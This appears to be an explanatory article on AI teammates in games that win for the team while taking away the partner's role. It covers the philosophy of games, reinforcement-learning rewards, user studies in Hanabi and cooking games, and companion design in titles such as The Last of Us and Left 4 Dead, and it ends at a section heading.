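# AI teammates and their partners' preferences about how to play, not only whether to win

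## Preferences about how a team plays, as opposed to whether it wins

An AI teammate is a program that works with a person toward a shared goal. It may fight on the person's side in a video game, write part of a piece of software, or share the steering in a driving lesson. Developers mostly train and grade these programs on results, such as how often the team wins. The partner, meaning the person who plays or works with the AI teammate, tends to want other things too, such as making the decisive move, choosing the plan, or learning something. A program guided only by the score can be unpleasant to play with even if it wins every match.

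*Enhancing Human Experience in Human-Agent Collaboration* (Gao, Liu and colleagues, 2024) illustrates the problem with a simple task. A human and an agent (a program that chooses actions) stand on opposite sides of an obstacle that only the agent can push or pull, and their team has to get a coin. The agent can push the obstacle to the human's side, walk through and pick up the coin itself, or it can pull the obstacle out of the human's way and let the human fetch the coin. The team completes the task either way, but if the agent fetches the coin, the human only watches.

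Two people at that obstacle could want different things. One wants the team to have the coin and does not care who carries it. This is an outcome preference, which concerns only the result. The other wants to be the one who gets it. This is a process preference, which concerns how the result comes about, including who acts, who decides and what anyone learns on the way.

Preferences about how a team plays come in at least three kinds, and they call for different behavior from the teammate. A partner may want the teammate to hold back from doing something that would raise the team's score. Gao and colleagues show a case close to this in *Honor of Kings*, a game between two teams of five. A player was trying to get a monster that is a resource for whoever gets it. Wukong, an agent trained only to win, competed for the monster and took it. Another agent, which Gao and colleagues had trained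 to advance the player's own goals, left the monster alone, and the player got it.

A partner may instead want the teammate to teach. The partner then cares about what they can do after the teammate has gone, and the immediate result hardly matters. *Introducing the Model Spec*, a 2024 OpenAI document on how the company's models should behave, gives the example of a math tutor for a ninth-grade algebra student. The developer instructs the tutor to give hints one step at a time and withhold the solution. Any current model could solve the exercise at once, but the student would then have the answer without having learned any algebra.

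A partner may also want to make the choices, even if the teammate does nearly all the work. In *What to Delegate, What to Preserve*, Wheeler, Rammouz and colleagues (2026) quote a survey respondent who wanted an AI to find and coordinate appointment times but to "ask for my approval before confirming any appointment." These wishes can conflict. A tutor that demonstrates a technique briefly takes over from the student. A game companion that sets up every kill and lets the player finish it still decides where the team goes.

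### Why anyone would take the harder route

All this looks odd to someone with only outcome preferences, who would see no reason to stop the agent from getting the coin sooner. The philosopher Bernard Suits started from the same oddity in games generally. Runners go all the way around the track when they could cut across the infield, and high-jumpers refuse to use a ladder. In *What Is a Game?*, Suits (1967) defines playing a game as trying to bring about some state of affairs under rules that limit the permitted means, where the player accepts the limits only because they make the activity possible. In *The Elements of Sport*, Suits (1973) shortens this to "the voluntary attempt to overcome unnecessary obstacles."

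The part about the player's reason is important because people limit their means for other reasons too. Suits imagines a rescuer who wants to save a man from a murderer but will not kill the murderer to do it. The rescuer is following a moral rule that has its own justification, whereas a high-jumper refuses the ladder only because there would be no high-jumping without that refusal.

One of Suits's examples closely resembles the AI case. A man is finding his way out of a labyrinth with paper walls when a friend in a helicopter offers him a lift. He accepts if he only wants to be outside and has been following the passages to avoid damaging the walls, but declines if he wants to get out by way of the labyrinth. An onlooker could not tell which he wants until the friend offers the lift.

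The man who declines can fairly be said to have an ordinary outcome preference, for being outside having walked every step. Suits considers a similar point about golf, that the golfer's end is to get the ball in the hole by strokes of a club, and that the golfer pursues this end as efficiently as anybody. This changes little for an AI teammate, because the important question is whether the score developers train it on includes how the team gets the result. The score counts whether the team got the coin, but usually not who picked it up.

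Suits's account of a runner's goals fits this case better than what he wrote about rules, since an agent that takes the coin breaks no rules. He points out that a distance runner may have three goals at once: to cross the line ahead of the others, to win, and to take part in a race. These goals are separate, because a runner can cross the line first without winning, by cheating, and can take part fully while losing. A domineering teammate fairly achieves the first two goals for its team, but its partner misses out on taking part.

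The philosopher C. Thi Nguyen, who builds on Suits, distinguishes achievement play from striving play in *Games and the Art of Agency* (2019). An achievement player wants the win, either for itself or for the money or honor that follows. A striving player takes on the aim of winning temporarily, for the sake of the struggle. To show that striving players exist, Nguyen, who plays racquetball with a spouse, supposes that the two are evenly matched and that a professional offers free lessons to Nguyen alone. An achievement player ought to accept, but it seems quite reasonable to refuse, because lopsided games would be no fun. Nguyen makes this decision off the court and still pursues the win wholeheartedly during the game.

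Nguyen argues that games offer experiences of acting, deciding and solving that nobody can have on another person's behalf. A teammate who makes the shot for a partner takes those experiences away. A spectator can admire an elegant chess move, but only the player feels their own abilities just meeting what the position requires. Philosophers disagree about what makes this worth having. Thomas Hurka locates the main value of games in difficult achievement. Nguyen, replying to Hurka in *Defending Games*, holds that aesthetic value matters at least as much, and also recognizes education and fitness. The case for process preferences doesn't depend on who is right, because a teammate that does the struggling for the partner defeats all of these values.

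A striving player has to try to win, so a teammate that throws the match spoils the struggle just as much as one that wins it alone. Suits makes a related point about inventing games. If the rules are too loose, the game is dull, as golf would be with a homing device that guaranteed a hole in one, and if they are too tight, nobody can play. A very strong teammate has much the same effect as the homing device.

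Neither philosopher's account covers everybody. Nguyen concedes that some games, such as certain storytelling games, involve no real obstacles. Nguyen (2020), in *Games*, also describes professional poker players and Olympic sprinters who play only to win. Many people play poker for both the money and the struggle. The same book distinguishes the goal players aim at during a game from their purpose in playing it. Someone who plays charades so aggressively that everyone else is miserable may reach the goal but fail entirely at the purpose. An AI teammate can similarly reach the goal in a way that defeats its partner's purpose in playing.

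Outside games, the reasons are less clear-cut, but research on work contains a similar idea. *Measuring Successful Cooperation in Human-AI Teamwork* (2026) develops questionnaires for people who work with AI. The questionnaires are based on the premise, which is not one of their findings, that the AI's contributions alone cannot create a sense of real teamwork and that people must also experience themselves as active members of the team.

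### Why an agent trained on the score takes over

Many game-playing agents learn by reinforcement learning. The program tries actions, receives a number called a reward when something its developers have chosen to count happens, and adjusts itself so that well-rewarded behavior becomes more likely. What it adjusts is its policy, the rule that turns what it has observed so far into its next action. Training pushes up the return, which Gao and colleagues define as the sum of all future rewards with later ones counting for less:

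G = R₁ + γR₂ + γ²R₃ + …

R₁ is the reward on the next step, R₂ the reward on the step after, and so on. The discount factor γ, a number from 0 up to but not including 1, makes a reward worth less the longer it takes to get. With γ at 0.95, a coin five steps away is worth 0.95⁴, or about 0.81, of a coin one step away.

A conference poster by Gao and colleagues gives values for the coin example. The task reward is +1 whoever gets the coin, while the human's experience is worth +1 if the human gets it and 0 if the agent does. The table adds the return from the task reward, calculated with a discount factor of 0.95 and invented walking times.

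| Who takes the coin | Task reward | Human experience | Return if each needs 5 steps | Return if the agent needs 4 steps and the partner 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent | +1 | 0 | 0.815 | 0.857 |
| Partner | +1 | +1 | 0.815 | 0.774 |

The returns don't depend on the human-experience column. When both players need five steps, the returns tie, so chance in training determines whether the agent leaves the coin to the partner. When the agent is two steps faster, taking the coin itself is worth about 0.08 more. Because training optimizes for the highest return, even this small gap leads the agent to take the coin every time, if training succeeds. A difference in reliability has the same effect. If the partner misses one coin in twenty, leaving the coin to them earns 0.95 on average before discounting, compared with 1 for an agent that never misses.

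Most partners of a strong agent will be a little slower and less reliable than it is, so we should expect an agent trained on team score alone to take over from them. Wukong's case was more extreme because its developers trained it in teams made up entirely of agents, so it never trained with a partner who had wishes of their own.

One remedy is to reward the agent for the human-experience column as well, and Gao and colleagues train their agent on a refined version of this idea. In the example, an extra reward of 0.11 whenever the partner takes the coin is just enough to reverse the ranking. But an agent with that bonus leaves the coin to every partner, so a partner who only wanted the team to have it waits two extra steps for an experience they didn't ask for.

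### Partners who only want the result

People often want to do some of a task themselves even when an AI could do all of it. Wheeler and colleagues asked 289 US adults who had used AI before how much of each of nine tasks from everyday life and work they would want an AI to do if it could do the whole task. They answered "all of it" in 15.0% of cases, "a lot" in 25.8% and "none" in 16.0%. Answers varied widely by task. For travel, 21.1% of answers were "all of it", while for mental health and emotional support, 31.8% were "none".

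Some people refuse an AI's help because they care about the outcome rather than the process. People who keep an AI away from their finances because it might make a mistake, for example, may well hand the job over once the AI is good enough. In the survey, one extra point of trust in the AI (on a five-point scale) was associated with wanting it to do 0.47 points more of the task. One extra point of worry that life would become less exciting or fulfilling was associated with wanting it to do 0.08 points less. That worry is closer to a process preference than trust is. Its association is small, but it remained after Wheeler and colleagues adjusted for trust, so distrust does not account for it. The survey asked about imagined tasks. Experiments such as *Human-AI Collaboration* (2025), in which people play alongside several differently programmed agents, get closer to what partners want in practice.

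In *Choose Your Agent* (Zhu, Thain and colleagues, 2026), 243 people played a bargaining game with three forms of AI help and then said which they would use if they played again. The largest group, 44.0%, chose an advisor that proposes a move and lets the person decide. Another 21.4% wanted no AI, 19.3% chose a delegate that acts without asking, and 15.2% chose a coach that comments on the person's own plan. One person who chose the delegate explained, "I prefer that someone else make the decision." The players had separate payoffs and no team score, so the result is evidence about handing over decisions more than about teammates. It also does not show that people who chose the advisor would give up money for control, because the instructions deliberately did not mention that the AI bargained better than people do.

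For people who chose the delegate, a teammate that always holds back is a bad one, because it reaches the coin more slowly or asks for approval they didn't want to give. Someone who plays for achievement then misses out on it. Gao and colleagues therefore make the balance between winning and the player's other goals an adjustable threshold, and note that the right setting depends on the human's preference.

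That preference may vary even within one person. In *Controlling Proactive Multimodal AI* (2026), people tried an assistant called SpotMe that could assist unprompted, ask, or stay silent until the user turned to it. Seven ended up preferring that it assist unprompted, four that it ask, and two that it stay silent, while three said it depended. One of those three wanted assistance on unfamiliar topics, but wanted SpotMe to ask when they felt confident or wanted to think something through themselves.

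## What people want from an AI teammate besides a high score

To find out how much the score matters to players, researchers have people play the same cooperative game with several AI teammates and then say which they prefer. In several experiments, the favorite was not the teammate that brought the highest team score, for reasons that differ from game to game, though in a recent experiment it clearly was.

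### A game in which the teammate can take the partner's points

In *Human-AI Collaboration*, Mayer, Song and colleagues had 287 people catch moving targets together with a bot. Each player has an avatar in a circular arena, and targets worth up to 15 points drift across it in straight lines. When the person clicks a target, their avatar heads for the best place to intercept it. Whoever reaches a target first gets its points, and the target disappears. The shared goal is a high team score, but the screen also shows separate scores for the person and the bot.

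When a player catches a target, the game releases a replacement only when the caught target would have left the arena anyway. The supply of points is therefore the same however well anyone plays, and every target the bot catches is one its partner cannot have. Mayer and colleagues ran a sparse version, with at most 5 targets in the arena at once, and a crowded one with at most 15. The two players are much more likely to chase the same target in the sparse version.

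All five bots use the same planner, which compares every possible sequence of up to three targets and picks the one worth the most. They differ in how they treat the partner. Each participant played a three-minute round with each of two bots, rated both, and then made a forced choice between them. Participants then repeated this at the other density with the same two bots, which were given new colors so that people would judge them afresh. The table shows how often people picked each bot over the other one they had played with.

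| Bot | What it does | Chosen, 5 targets | Chosen, 15 targets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignorant | Follows the planner without any information about what the partner is after | 20% | 23% |
| Omit | Leaves alone the target the partner has clicked and any on the partner's way to it | 65% | 62% |
| Divide | Does the same as Omit, and stays out of the partner's half of the arena | 49% | 68% |
| Delay | Does the same as Omit, but waits between targets about as long as the partner does | 50% | 54% |
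| Bottom-Feeder | Does the same as Omit, but goes for the least valuable targets | 67% | 44% |

The Ignorant bot scored more points than any other bot at both densities, and its partners scored the fewest. With 5 targets, its teams had the highest combined score, narrowly ahead of Omit's. With 15 targets, Omit's teams were slightly ahead, by a margin that could easily be chance. People didn't have much reason to reject the Ignorant bot at either density if all they wanted was a good team score, but they rejected it about four times out of five.

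The Ignorant and Omit bots differ only in whether they leave the partner's target alone. Among people who played with both, 82% chose Omit in the sparse game and 71% did in the crowded game. One participant wrote of a preferred bot that "it would get out of the way and let me grab the target."

Holding back more did not always make a bot more popular. People scored highest in the sparse game when they played with Delay, which slows to their pace, but 77% of those who had tried both Delay and Omit preferred Omit. Bottom-Feeder was the favorite when targets were scarce, because it left all the valuable ones to its partner. In the crowded game, where a partner couldn't catch all the valuable targets, Bottom-Feeder passed up points that nobody else was going to get. People then rated it less competent than even the Ignorant bot, and 84% preferred Omit.

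### What predicted people's choices

To find out what lay behind the choices, Mayer and colleagues used the Bradley-Terry model, a standard way to analyze choices between pairs of things. The model gives each option a number called its utility, and the difference between two utilities determines how likely people are to choose one option over the other:

log(P(X) / P(Y)) = U(X) − U(Y)

P(X) is the probability that someone choosing between bots X and Y picks X. It is 50% if the bots' utilities are equal and about 73% if X's utility is higher by 1.

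Utilities make it possible to combine results from different pairings. In the sparse game, 82% of people chose Omit over Ignorant, a utility difference of 1.52, and 56% chose Bottom-Feeder over Omit, a difference of 0.24. These add up to 1.76, so about 85% would be expected to choose Bottom-Feeder over Ignorant. The actual figure was 82%.

Mayer and colleagues then modeled each bot's utility as a weighted sum of features of the round and estimated the weights from people's choices. The features included the person's score, the bot's score, the gap between the two, the number of times the players' paths crossed, and the number of "steals", in which the bot caught a target that the person was already going for. A negative weight means that people tended to reject the bot with more of that feature.

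In the sparse game, steals had a weight of −0.75 and the score gap −0.30. In the crowded game, the gap had a weight of −0.47, and the evidence on steals was too weak to establish an effect, presumably because someone who loses one target out of fifteen can easily find another. Neither the person's own score nor the bot's had a clear effect in either game. People minded the gap less when they were ahead than when the bot was.

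Mayer and colleagues conclude that people are averse to inequality and want to contribute meaningfully to the team. The finding on steals supports this more firmly than the finding on the gap. The gap is the difference between the two scores, so a preference for equal scores is hard to distinguish from a preference for scoring more and having the bot score less. But the ratings suggest that people weren't just trying to do better than the bot, since agreeing with "I contributed more to the team's performance" did not make someone more likely to choose that bot.

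These measurements of play predicted only 62% of choices correctly at both densities, compared with about 50% for guessing. People's ratings of the bots predicted 84% in the sparse game and 81% in the crowded one. In the sparse game, the best predictors were how much people felt they and the bot were a team and how similar they found its playing style to their own. In the crowded game, the best predictor was fun, followed by how easy the bot was to play with. People's ratings of the bot's competence did not predict their choices at either density.

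Part of the gap between 62% and 84% may come from people expressing the same opinion twice, since they rated both bots side by side and chose one immediately afterward. Whether somebody had fun with a bot predicts their choice well, but a developer can't learn from that rating what the bot did to make it fun. Steals predict the choice less well, but a developer can count them and train a bot to avoid them.

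### Hanabi, where nobody can take another player's turn

People can also dislike a bot teammate that takes nothing from them. Much of the evidence comes from Hanabi, a cooperative card game in which players see everyone's cards except their own. In the two-player version, each player holds five cards, and the team tries to build five piles, one for each color, each running from 1 to 5. On each turn, a player plays a card, discards one, or gives a hint by pointing out all the cards of one color or one number in the other player's hand. Hints are limited, and the game ends after three wrongly played cards. A perfect score is 25.

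Because hints are scarce, good players read more into them than their literal meaning. A hint about a card someone has just drawn may mean they should play it at once. Partners who understand such conventions do very well, but a bot that learns by playing with copies of itself can end up with conventions nobody else understands.

Researchers use two scores. If V(i, j) is the average result when agents i and j play together, an agent's self-play score is V(i, i), its result with a copy of itself. Its cross-play score is the average of V(i, j) over partners it did not train with. The two scores can differ greatly. *The Hanabi Challenge* (2019), which proposed the game Hanabi as a test for AI, reported that learning agents from separate training runs scored barely above zero together, even though they did well with copies of themselves.

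A training method called Other-Play was meant to help agents play with unfamiliar partners by stopping them from relying on arbitrary conventions. It raised the cross-play score to 22.5, close to its self-play score of 24.1. An agent that worked so well with unfamiliar bots seemed likely to work well with people too.

In 2021 Siu, Peña and colleagues tested this in *Evaluation of Human-AI Teams for Learned and Rule-Based Agents in Hanabi*. They had 29 people play three games with an Other-Play agent and three with SmartBot, which follows hand-written rules. The scores did not differ significantly, although a study of this size could miss a modest difference. But people's opinions of the two agents differed greatly, and they favored SmartBot on nearly every question about teamwork, trust and understanding.

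MIT Lincoln Laboratory, where most of the researchers worked, reported that all 29 participants preferred SmartBot. One participant found the Other-Play agent's moves so stressful that they got a headache. Another thought SmartBot was dumb but workable, and that the other agent knew the rules but did not play like part of a team. Participants who considered themselves experts were more likely to give up on the Other-Play agent.

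*In Pursuit of Predictive Models of Human Preferences Toward AI Teammates* (Siu, Peña and colleagues, 2025) is the larger follow-up. In it, 241 people each played four games with one bot and four with another, from a pool of eight. The pool included SmartBot, several agents trained by reinforcement learning, and RandomBot, which picks legal moves at random. After each set of games, people answered six questions, and their answers were added up to give a teamwork rating. The table shows how strongly that rating correlated with various measures, on a scale where 0 means no linear relationship and 1 or −1 means a perfect one.

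| Measure | All eight bots | Without RandomBot |
|---|---|---|
| Score that the person and the bot reached together | 0.35 | 0.20 |
| Bot's self-play score | 0.45 | 0.17 |
| Bot's cross-play score with bots from other algorithms | 0.37 | 0.05 (not significant) |
| Variety in the bot's moves | −0.09 (not significant) | 0.30 |
| How closely each move depends on the one before it | 0.52 | 0.33 |
| How often the bot discards a card it could safely have played | −0.45 | −0.20 |
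| How often the bot plays a card it knows is playable | 0.42 | 0.17 |

RandomBot loses quickly and nobody likes it, so including it makes almost any sensible measure seem to predict ratings well. The right-hand column, which leaves it out, is more relevant to a developer choosing between competent bots. In that column, the score a person reached with a bot accounts for only about 4% of the variation in how they rated it (0.20 squared). Cross-play with other kinds of bots, which researchers had taken as a sign that an agent would suit people, is essentially useless for predicting ratings. The two agents with the best cross-play results, one of them the Other-Play agent, got poor ratings.

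Siu and colleagues fitted a curve instead of a straight line to the relationship between ratings and how closely moves depend on each other. Ratings were highest for bots in the middle of the range. Bots whose moves depended very closely on the previous move did about as badly as RandomBot, perhaps because they coordinated in ways that people could not follow.

These correlations are too uncertain to rank the measures by, though. Without RandomBot there are only seven bots, and each has a single self-play score no matter how many people rated it. One bot that people happened to like for some other reason could easily move a correlation from 0.2 to 0.3. Still, it seems safe to conclude that none of the measures comes close to predicting what people will think of a teammate.

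### The cost of moves that look irrational

Some moves in Hanabi are bad whatever the other player does. One is discarding a card known to be playable, since playing it would have earned a point. Siu and colleagues estimate that each additional percentage point of such discards lowers the teamwork rating by 9 points out of 35. No bot other than RandomBot did this in more than about half a percent of its moves, so these discards account for a rating difference of about 4.5 points between the best and worst of the competent bots, which is still a lot for such a rare mistake.

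Participants could also press a button to mark their partner's last move as questionable. Of the bot's plays that they marked, 43% used a card the bot should have known was unplayable. Of the discards they marked, only 13% were of cards known to be playable. People evidently objected to many moves that were not plain blunders, including some that may have been good moves they didn't understand.

Siu and colleagues compare these moves to move 37 in the 2016 match between the program AlphaGo and the Go champion Lee Sedol. Commentators thought that move was a mistake until it proved pivotal. Such a move is impressive from an opponent, but a teammate has to respond to it without knowing whether it was brilliant or a blunder. The researchers suggest training bots to avoid moves that only look bad, or having them explain such moves in advance. It is still unknown whether either would raise ratings,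 because the experiment used only existing bots, and none could explain its moves.

In the 2025 study, people gave some of their highest ratings to agents trained with off-belief learning, which counters the impression from the earlier study that people dislike bots that learn. The simplest of these agents acts only on what the hints and cards literally reveal, and does not assume that its partner follows any convention. The off-belief learning agents also scored higher with people than the Other-Play agent did. So even in Hanabi, when two bots differ in how well they coordinate, people tend to like the higher-scoring one.

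### A cooking game in which the top scorer was the favorite

The clearest case of score and preference going together comes from Yang, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *Partially Observable Zero-shot coordination by Predicting Intention of Partner*. They had 66 people play a cooking game with three different bots, for two minutes with each. Players chop and grill meat or mushrooms, boil rice, assemble burritos and deliver them before the orders expire. They also wash plates and put out fires. Each player sees only the part of the kitchen around them, so teammates often lose sight of each other.

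The researchers' own bot, PIP, estimates where its partner is when it can't see them and what they are likely to do next. Teams with PIP scored 476 on average, compared with 370 and 356 for teams with the two older bots, GOAT and GAMMA. When participants ranked the three, 48 of the 66, or 72.7%, put PIP first. PIP also had the best average rating in all six categories of the questionnaire, including predictability, where it got 4.8 out of 7 and the others got 3.3 and 3.1.

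The two games put people in different positions, which is why this looks like the opposite of what Mayer and colleagues found. Making a burrito takes many steps, so a bot that has started on the rice leaves its partner with plenty to do. Most of the bot's work makes the partner's work more useful, because the partner can't serve a burrito without rice. A bot that fails to predict its partner gets in the way and wastes time, which both annoys the partner and lowers the score.

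PIP's designers trained all three bots for the team's score, and both players get the same reward for a delivery, whoever carries the plate. They didn't try to make PIP more considerate about who does what. PIP differs from the others in how well it anticipates its partner, so the experiment is good evidence that people like a bot that coordinates well. We can't tell from it whether they would have liked PIP even more if it had left, say, the deliveries to them.

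There is weak evidence that people care which tasks they do. In a cooking experiment in *CoGrid & the Multi-User Gymnasium* (2026), people playing with an AI tended to deliver the dishes and leave the AI to put onions in the pot, with no visible effect on the team's performance. They may have wanted to complete the dish themselves. But the AI's own habits may have left deliveries to them, and the experimenters did not ask whether they cared who did what.

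In *Beyond Partner Diversity*, Sheng and Paleja (2026) found a similar agreement between score and opinion among 30 people who played *Overcooked*, the cooking game used in much of this research. Their own bot scored significantly higher than its rivals in some kitchens, and people generally rated it favorably. Their version of the game waits for every player to choose an action before anything happens, so a bot cannot take over by being faster, which is one of the main reasons strong teammates dominate. Twenty of the participants played in teams of two people and a bot, and they trusted the other person more than any of the bots.

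### When score and preference come apart

Scarce targets create a conflict between the team's score and the partner's that mostly doesn't arise in a busy kitchen. Suppose a target is worth 10 points and the partner, already on the way, has a 90% chance of catching it. If the bot has nothing else to do and is certain to get there first, taking the target raises the team's expected score from 9 to 10 but lowers the partner's from 9 to 0. A bot trained on team score will take it, just as such an agent takes the coin in the obstacle task.

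Now suppose a second target, worth 5 points, is one that only the bot can reach in time. If the bot goes for it and leaves the first target to its partner, the team can expect 14 points, while taking the partner's target still yields 10. Leaving the partner's target alone therefore gains the team four points, whereas it loses them one when there is no second target. This matches the results for Omit, whose teams scored slightly below Ignorant's when targets were scarce and at least as well when they were plentiful.

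The team's score and the partner's preferences are most likely to diverge when the bot competes with its partner for the same actions and there is little else worth doing. A better bot makes this worse because it wins more of these contests. If the bot merely coordinates badly, both the score and the partner's experience suffer, so a developer who trains it for a higher score with realistic partners will probably also make it more pleasant to play with, which is essentially what Yang and colleagues did.

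Hanabi is also a coordination problem, but the score is a poor guide to what people think of the bot. Part of the reason may be that a single game's score also depends on the cards and the person's own skill, so it is a noisy measure of how good the bot was. People also see every move the bot makes, and one baffling discard can outweigh a decent final score. Both explanations could hold even if people didn't want a larger role. Someone who disliked the Other-Play agent because its hints made no sense would not like it any better if it held back.

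A low rating alone does not show whether a bot takes over or baffles people, and this distinction affects what a developer should do about it. Omit's remedy, leaving alone whatever the partner is going for, suits a bot that takes over. A bot that baffles people needs conventions they can follow, which is more a matter of competence than of consideration.

### What short games with strangers leave open

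The two problems are harder to sort out because most questionnaires mix them together. The teamwork rating that Siu and colleagues used combines good teamwork, trust, predictability, how well the person and the bot understood each other, and how well the team would do in future. None of its six questions covers who made the important moves or who chose the plan, so a bot could score highly on all six and still leave its partner with nothing interesting to do.

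*Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination* (2026) used statements that come closer to measuring a partner's wish to act, in a cooking experiment with 73 people. One was "The agent frequently got in my way." But people might agree with that because the bot clumsily blocked a corridor, which has nothing to do with that wish, or because it kept taking the dish they were about to deliver, which does.

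Winning also affects people's opinions. In *Understanding Role Switching in Human-AI Collaboration through Multimodal Behavioral Signals* (2025), people played 21 games with an AI teammate. Those who won rated the team's cohesion at 2.82 on average, and those who lost or drew rated it at 1.94. The size of the difference is uncertain with so few games, but it suggests that PIP's high ratings should be treated with caution. Some of the people who called PIP predictable and adaptable may mostly have been pleased with their score.

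Payment could push the results in either direction. Participants in the 2025 Hanabi experiment earned an extra dollar for every point of their average score, which gave them a reason to like a high-scoring bot and makes the weak correlation more striking. Mayer and colleagues paid everyone a flat $5, so their participants preferred a considerate bot when choosing it cost them little or no money. Measuring how much people would give up to keep a role for themselves requires an experiment in which they actually give something up.

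All these experiments were short. People played with each bot for six minutes in the target game and two minutes in the burrito game, and they played four games of Hanabi in the 2025 study. In the 2021 study, scores rose significantly from the first set of games to the second, so people were still learning while they formed their opinions. A baffling bot may become a good partner once people learn its habits. A bot that takes the best targets might become more annoying over a month of play, or its partner might stop caring.

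The participants were also strangers to their teammates, and many were playing because researchers had recruited them, not because they had chosen the game, so few of them may have been striving players. The Hanabi experts gave up on the Other-Play agent more readily than others did, which at least suggests that people who know a game well are harder to please.

To isolate a preference about how to play, an experiment would need two bots that are equally easy to understand and bring the same team score, but leave different things for the partner to do. The Omit and Ignorant bots come close to meeting these conditions in the crowded game. Their teams' scores were statistically indistinguishable, and people's ratings of how well they understood each bot's intentions showed no clear difference, but 71% chose the bot that left their targets alone.

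## Game companions written to leave the action to the player

The most direct way to stop a teammate from taking over is to forbid it. Game designers have done this for years with companions, the computer-controlled characters that travel and fight alongside a player. Programmers write most companions' rules by hand instead of having them learn from a score, so if a companion kills too many enemies, someone can make it shoot less often. The rules in a finished game therefore reflect what its makers thought players would mind, sometimes after an early version had gone wrong. Much of the evidence comes from the makers' own talks and interviews. They seldom compared rules in experiments, so their accounts are better evidence of what they tried than of what worked.

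### Ellie in *The Last of Us*

In *The Last of Us* (2013), the player controls Joel, who crosses a ruined United States with a 14-year-old girl called Ellie. A fungus has turned much of the population into violent "infected", and many survivors are dangerous too. The computer controls Ellie for most of the game, and the story depends on the player growing fond of her. In *Ellie*, a conference talk about programming her at the studio Naughty Dog, Max Dyckhoff set out to explain how the team made her behavior during play fit her character in the story.

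According to Kill Screen's *How Ellie's pathfinding made you love her*, a report on the talk, Ellie wandered off in early versions and picked fights with the infected, who kept grabbing her, and the player had to stop everything to save her. This was annoying and made her seem more helpless than the writers intended. Siliconera's *The Last Of Us*, an interview with the game's director, Bruce Straley, said the game would not be one long escort mission, a task in which the player has to keep a weak character alive. The programmers made Ellie stay near Joel, had enemies grab her less often, and let her stab them in the back.

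*The NPC AI of The Last of Us* (Panwar, 2022) describes how the game finds Ellie a place to stand. The game uses raycasts, which test whether anything blocks a straight line between two points. It first casts lines from the player into the surrounding area where Ellie can walk, and each unblocked line gives a candidate position. It then casts a line forward from each candidate to avoid places where she would soon run into a wall. Finally, it casts lines from the player to those forward points to check that no obstacle will separate the two as they move.

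One reason to keep Ellie right beside Joel, Panwar explains, is that if something goes wrong, the player can put it down to their own mistake, since Joel shouldn't have been so exposed either. If she is off on her own, the player suffers for a decision they didn't make. Hiding her far away would avoid that, but in Wccftech's *The Last of Us Part II Companion and Enemy AI*, a developer of the sequel points out that an ally who hangs far back may never be seen, but leaves the player feeling lonely.

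Even a companion who stays close sometimes crosses an enemy's line of sight. Late in development, Naughty Dog decided that enemies would not notice Ellie when she ran ahead, which Kill Screen calls a difficult compromise on realism. A player sneaking past a guard wants to succeed or fail by their own sneaking, and a companion who gives them away spoils that about as much as one who kills the guard for them. The designers changed the enemies rather than Ellie, so strictly speaking she is not holding back. They could do this because they controlled the whole game, whereas a developer who adds a teammate to a match against human opponents can't make those opponents ignore it.

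Once Ellie could shoot, she caused the opposite problem, killing so many enemies that the game became too easy. The programmers lowered her rate of fire and added an animation of her looking indecisive. When she was off-screen, they had her shoot at enemies that did not exist, presumably so that the player would still hear her fighting. They also had her hand over health packs only occasionally, because the team wanted players to see her as a helpful companion and "not an ammo dispenser," as Dyckhoff put it. Players spend much of *The Last of Us* searching for scarce supplies, and a more generous Ellie would have done that part of the game for them too.

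These limits could easily have made her useless again. Part of the solution was to give her ways to help that still leave the player something to do. She occasionally throws a bottle at the head of an attacker lunging at Joel. The player is likely to be grateful for the help at that moment, but still has to finish the fight.

Players seem to care about companions as characters. Panwar cites an online survey by Katharina Emmerich and colleagues in which players rated personality at 3.82 on a scale from 0 to 4, significance to the story at 3.70, and sensitivity to context at 3.53. All three averages are near the top of the scale, so their order means little. The Ringer quotes the same researchers, who wrote that companions can "greatly increase or impair game enjoyment," which helps explain why Naughty Dog put so much work into one character.

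### Bullets that do less than they appear to

In almost all of its earlier games, Naughty Dog weakened companions in another way, by having them do what Anthony Newman, the developer in the Wccftech article, calls "fake damage". Allies visibly shot enemies, but their bullets did far less harm than the player's. The studio gave this up for *The Last of Us Part II* (2020). GamesRadar's *The Last of Us 2 allies will be a lot more useful* quotes Newman as saying that an ally's bullets now do exactly as much damage as the player's. A player who sees the ally Dina hit an enemy a couple of times can work out that one more shot will be enough.

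Secretly weakening a companion's bullets can mislead the player. Suppose an enemy falls after three hits and the companion has already hit him twice. If her bullets count in full, the player needs one more hit. If each secretly counts for a third of a hit, the player needs three, and a player who planned on one is in trouble. The companion could do the same damage on average with full-strength bullets by hitting a third as often. The player would have just as much fighting to do and could trust what they saw.

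### Elizabeth and the survivor bots

In *BioShock Infinite*, also from 2013, the companion, Elizabeth, leaves all the shooting to the player. Enemies ignore her, so the player never has to protect her. During a fight she finds ammunition and health supplies and throws them to the player. She can also open "tears", which bring in things such as cover or a gun turret from another world, but the player chooses which one she opens. Panwar contrasts her special abilities with Ellie's dependence on the player. Elizabeth also gives out supplies more freely than Ellie, which probably suits a game built around spectacular fights better than one about scarcity.

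In *Left 4 Dead* (2008), four survivors fight through crowds of zombies, and bots fill any place that a person doesn't take, including when somebody leaves for a break. In *The AI Systems of Left 4 Dead*, Booth, who worked on the game at Valve, describes these bots as proxies for human players. Because the bots are compared with people, players have to believe that they are fair. The bots have simulated aim and reaction times, and simulated senses that give them imperfect knowledge.

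Players also have to trust the bots, so Valve wrote firmer rules for this. The bots give human teammates priority over other bots. Their shots cannot hurt a teammate, and they never use Molotovs, bottles of fuel that set the ground on fire. If a bot ends up far from where it should be, the game teleports it back near the team when no human is looking.

The ban on Molotovs is an especially clear example of bots holding back. A well-placed Molotov can stop a whole crowd of zombies, so the team must sometimes lose health because the bots never throw one. But the fire burns survivors too, and players would probably remember one bad throw for longer than several good ones. Valve could have tried to program the bots to recognize safe throws, but a complete ban is much easier to write, players can rely on it, and it saves the Molotovs for them.

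Most of these rules prevent harm. Unlike Ellie's, they don't reserve the best moments for the player, perhaps because there is less need to. Booth says a mob has 20 to 30 zombies, and a separate system that controls the pace of the game keeps sending more, so a bot that shoots one takes little away from anyone. Similarly, in Mayer and colleagues' target-catching game, losing a target to the bot clearly bothered people only when there were few targets. Fights in *The Last of Us* tend to involve a handful of enemies, so each one Ellie kills is a larger share of the action.

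Booth also lists rescuing incapacitated humans as a difficult issue. A survivor who has lost all their health lies on the ground until a teammate helps them up. A bot that rushes over may abandon a fight or get itself killed. If it holds back, the player is out of the action, so even a player who wants to do everything personally needs the bot to act then.

### Missing on purpose and declining to act

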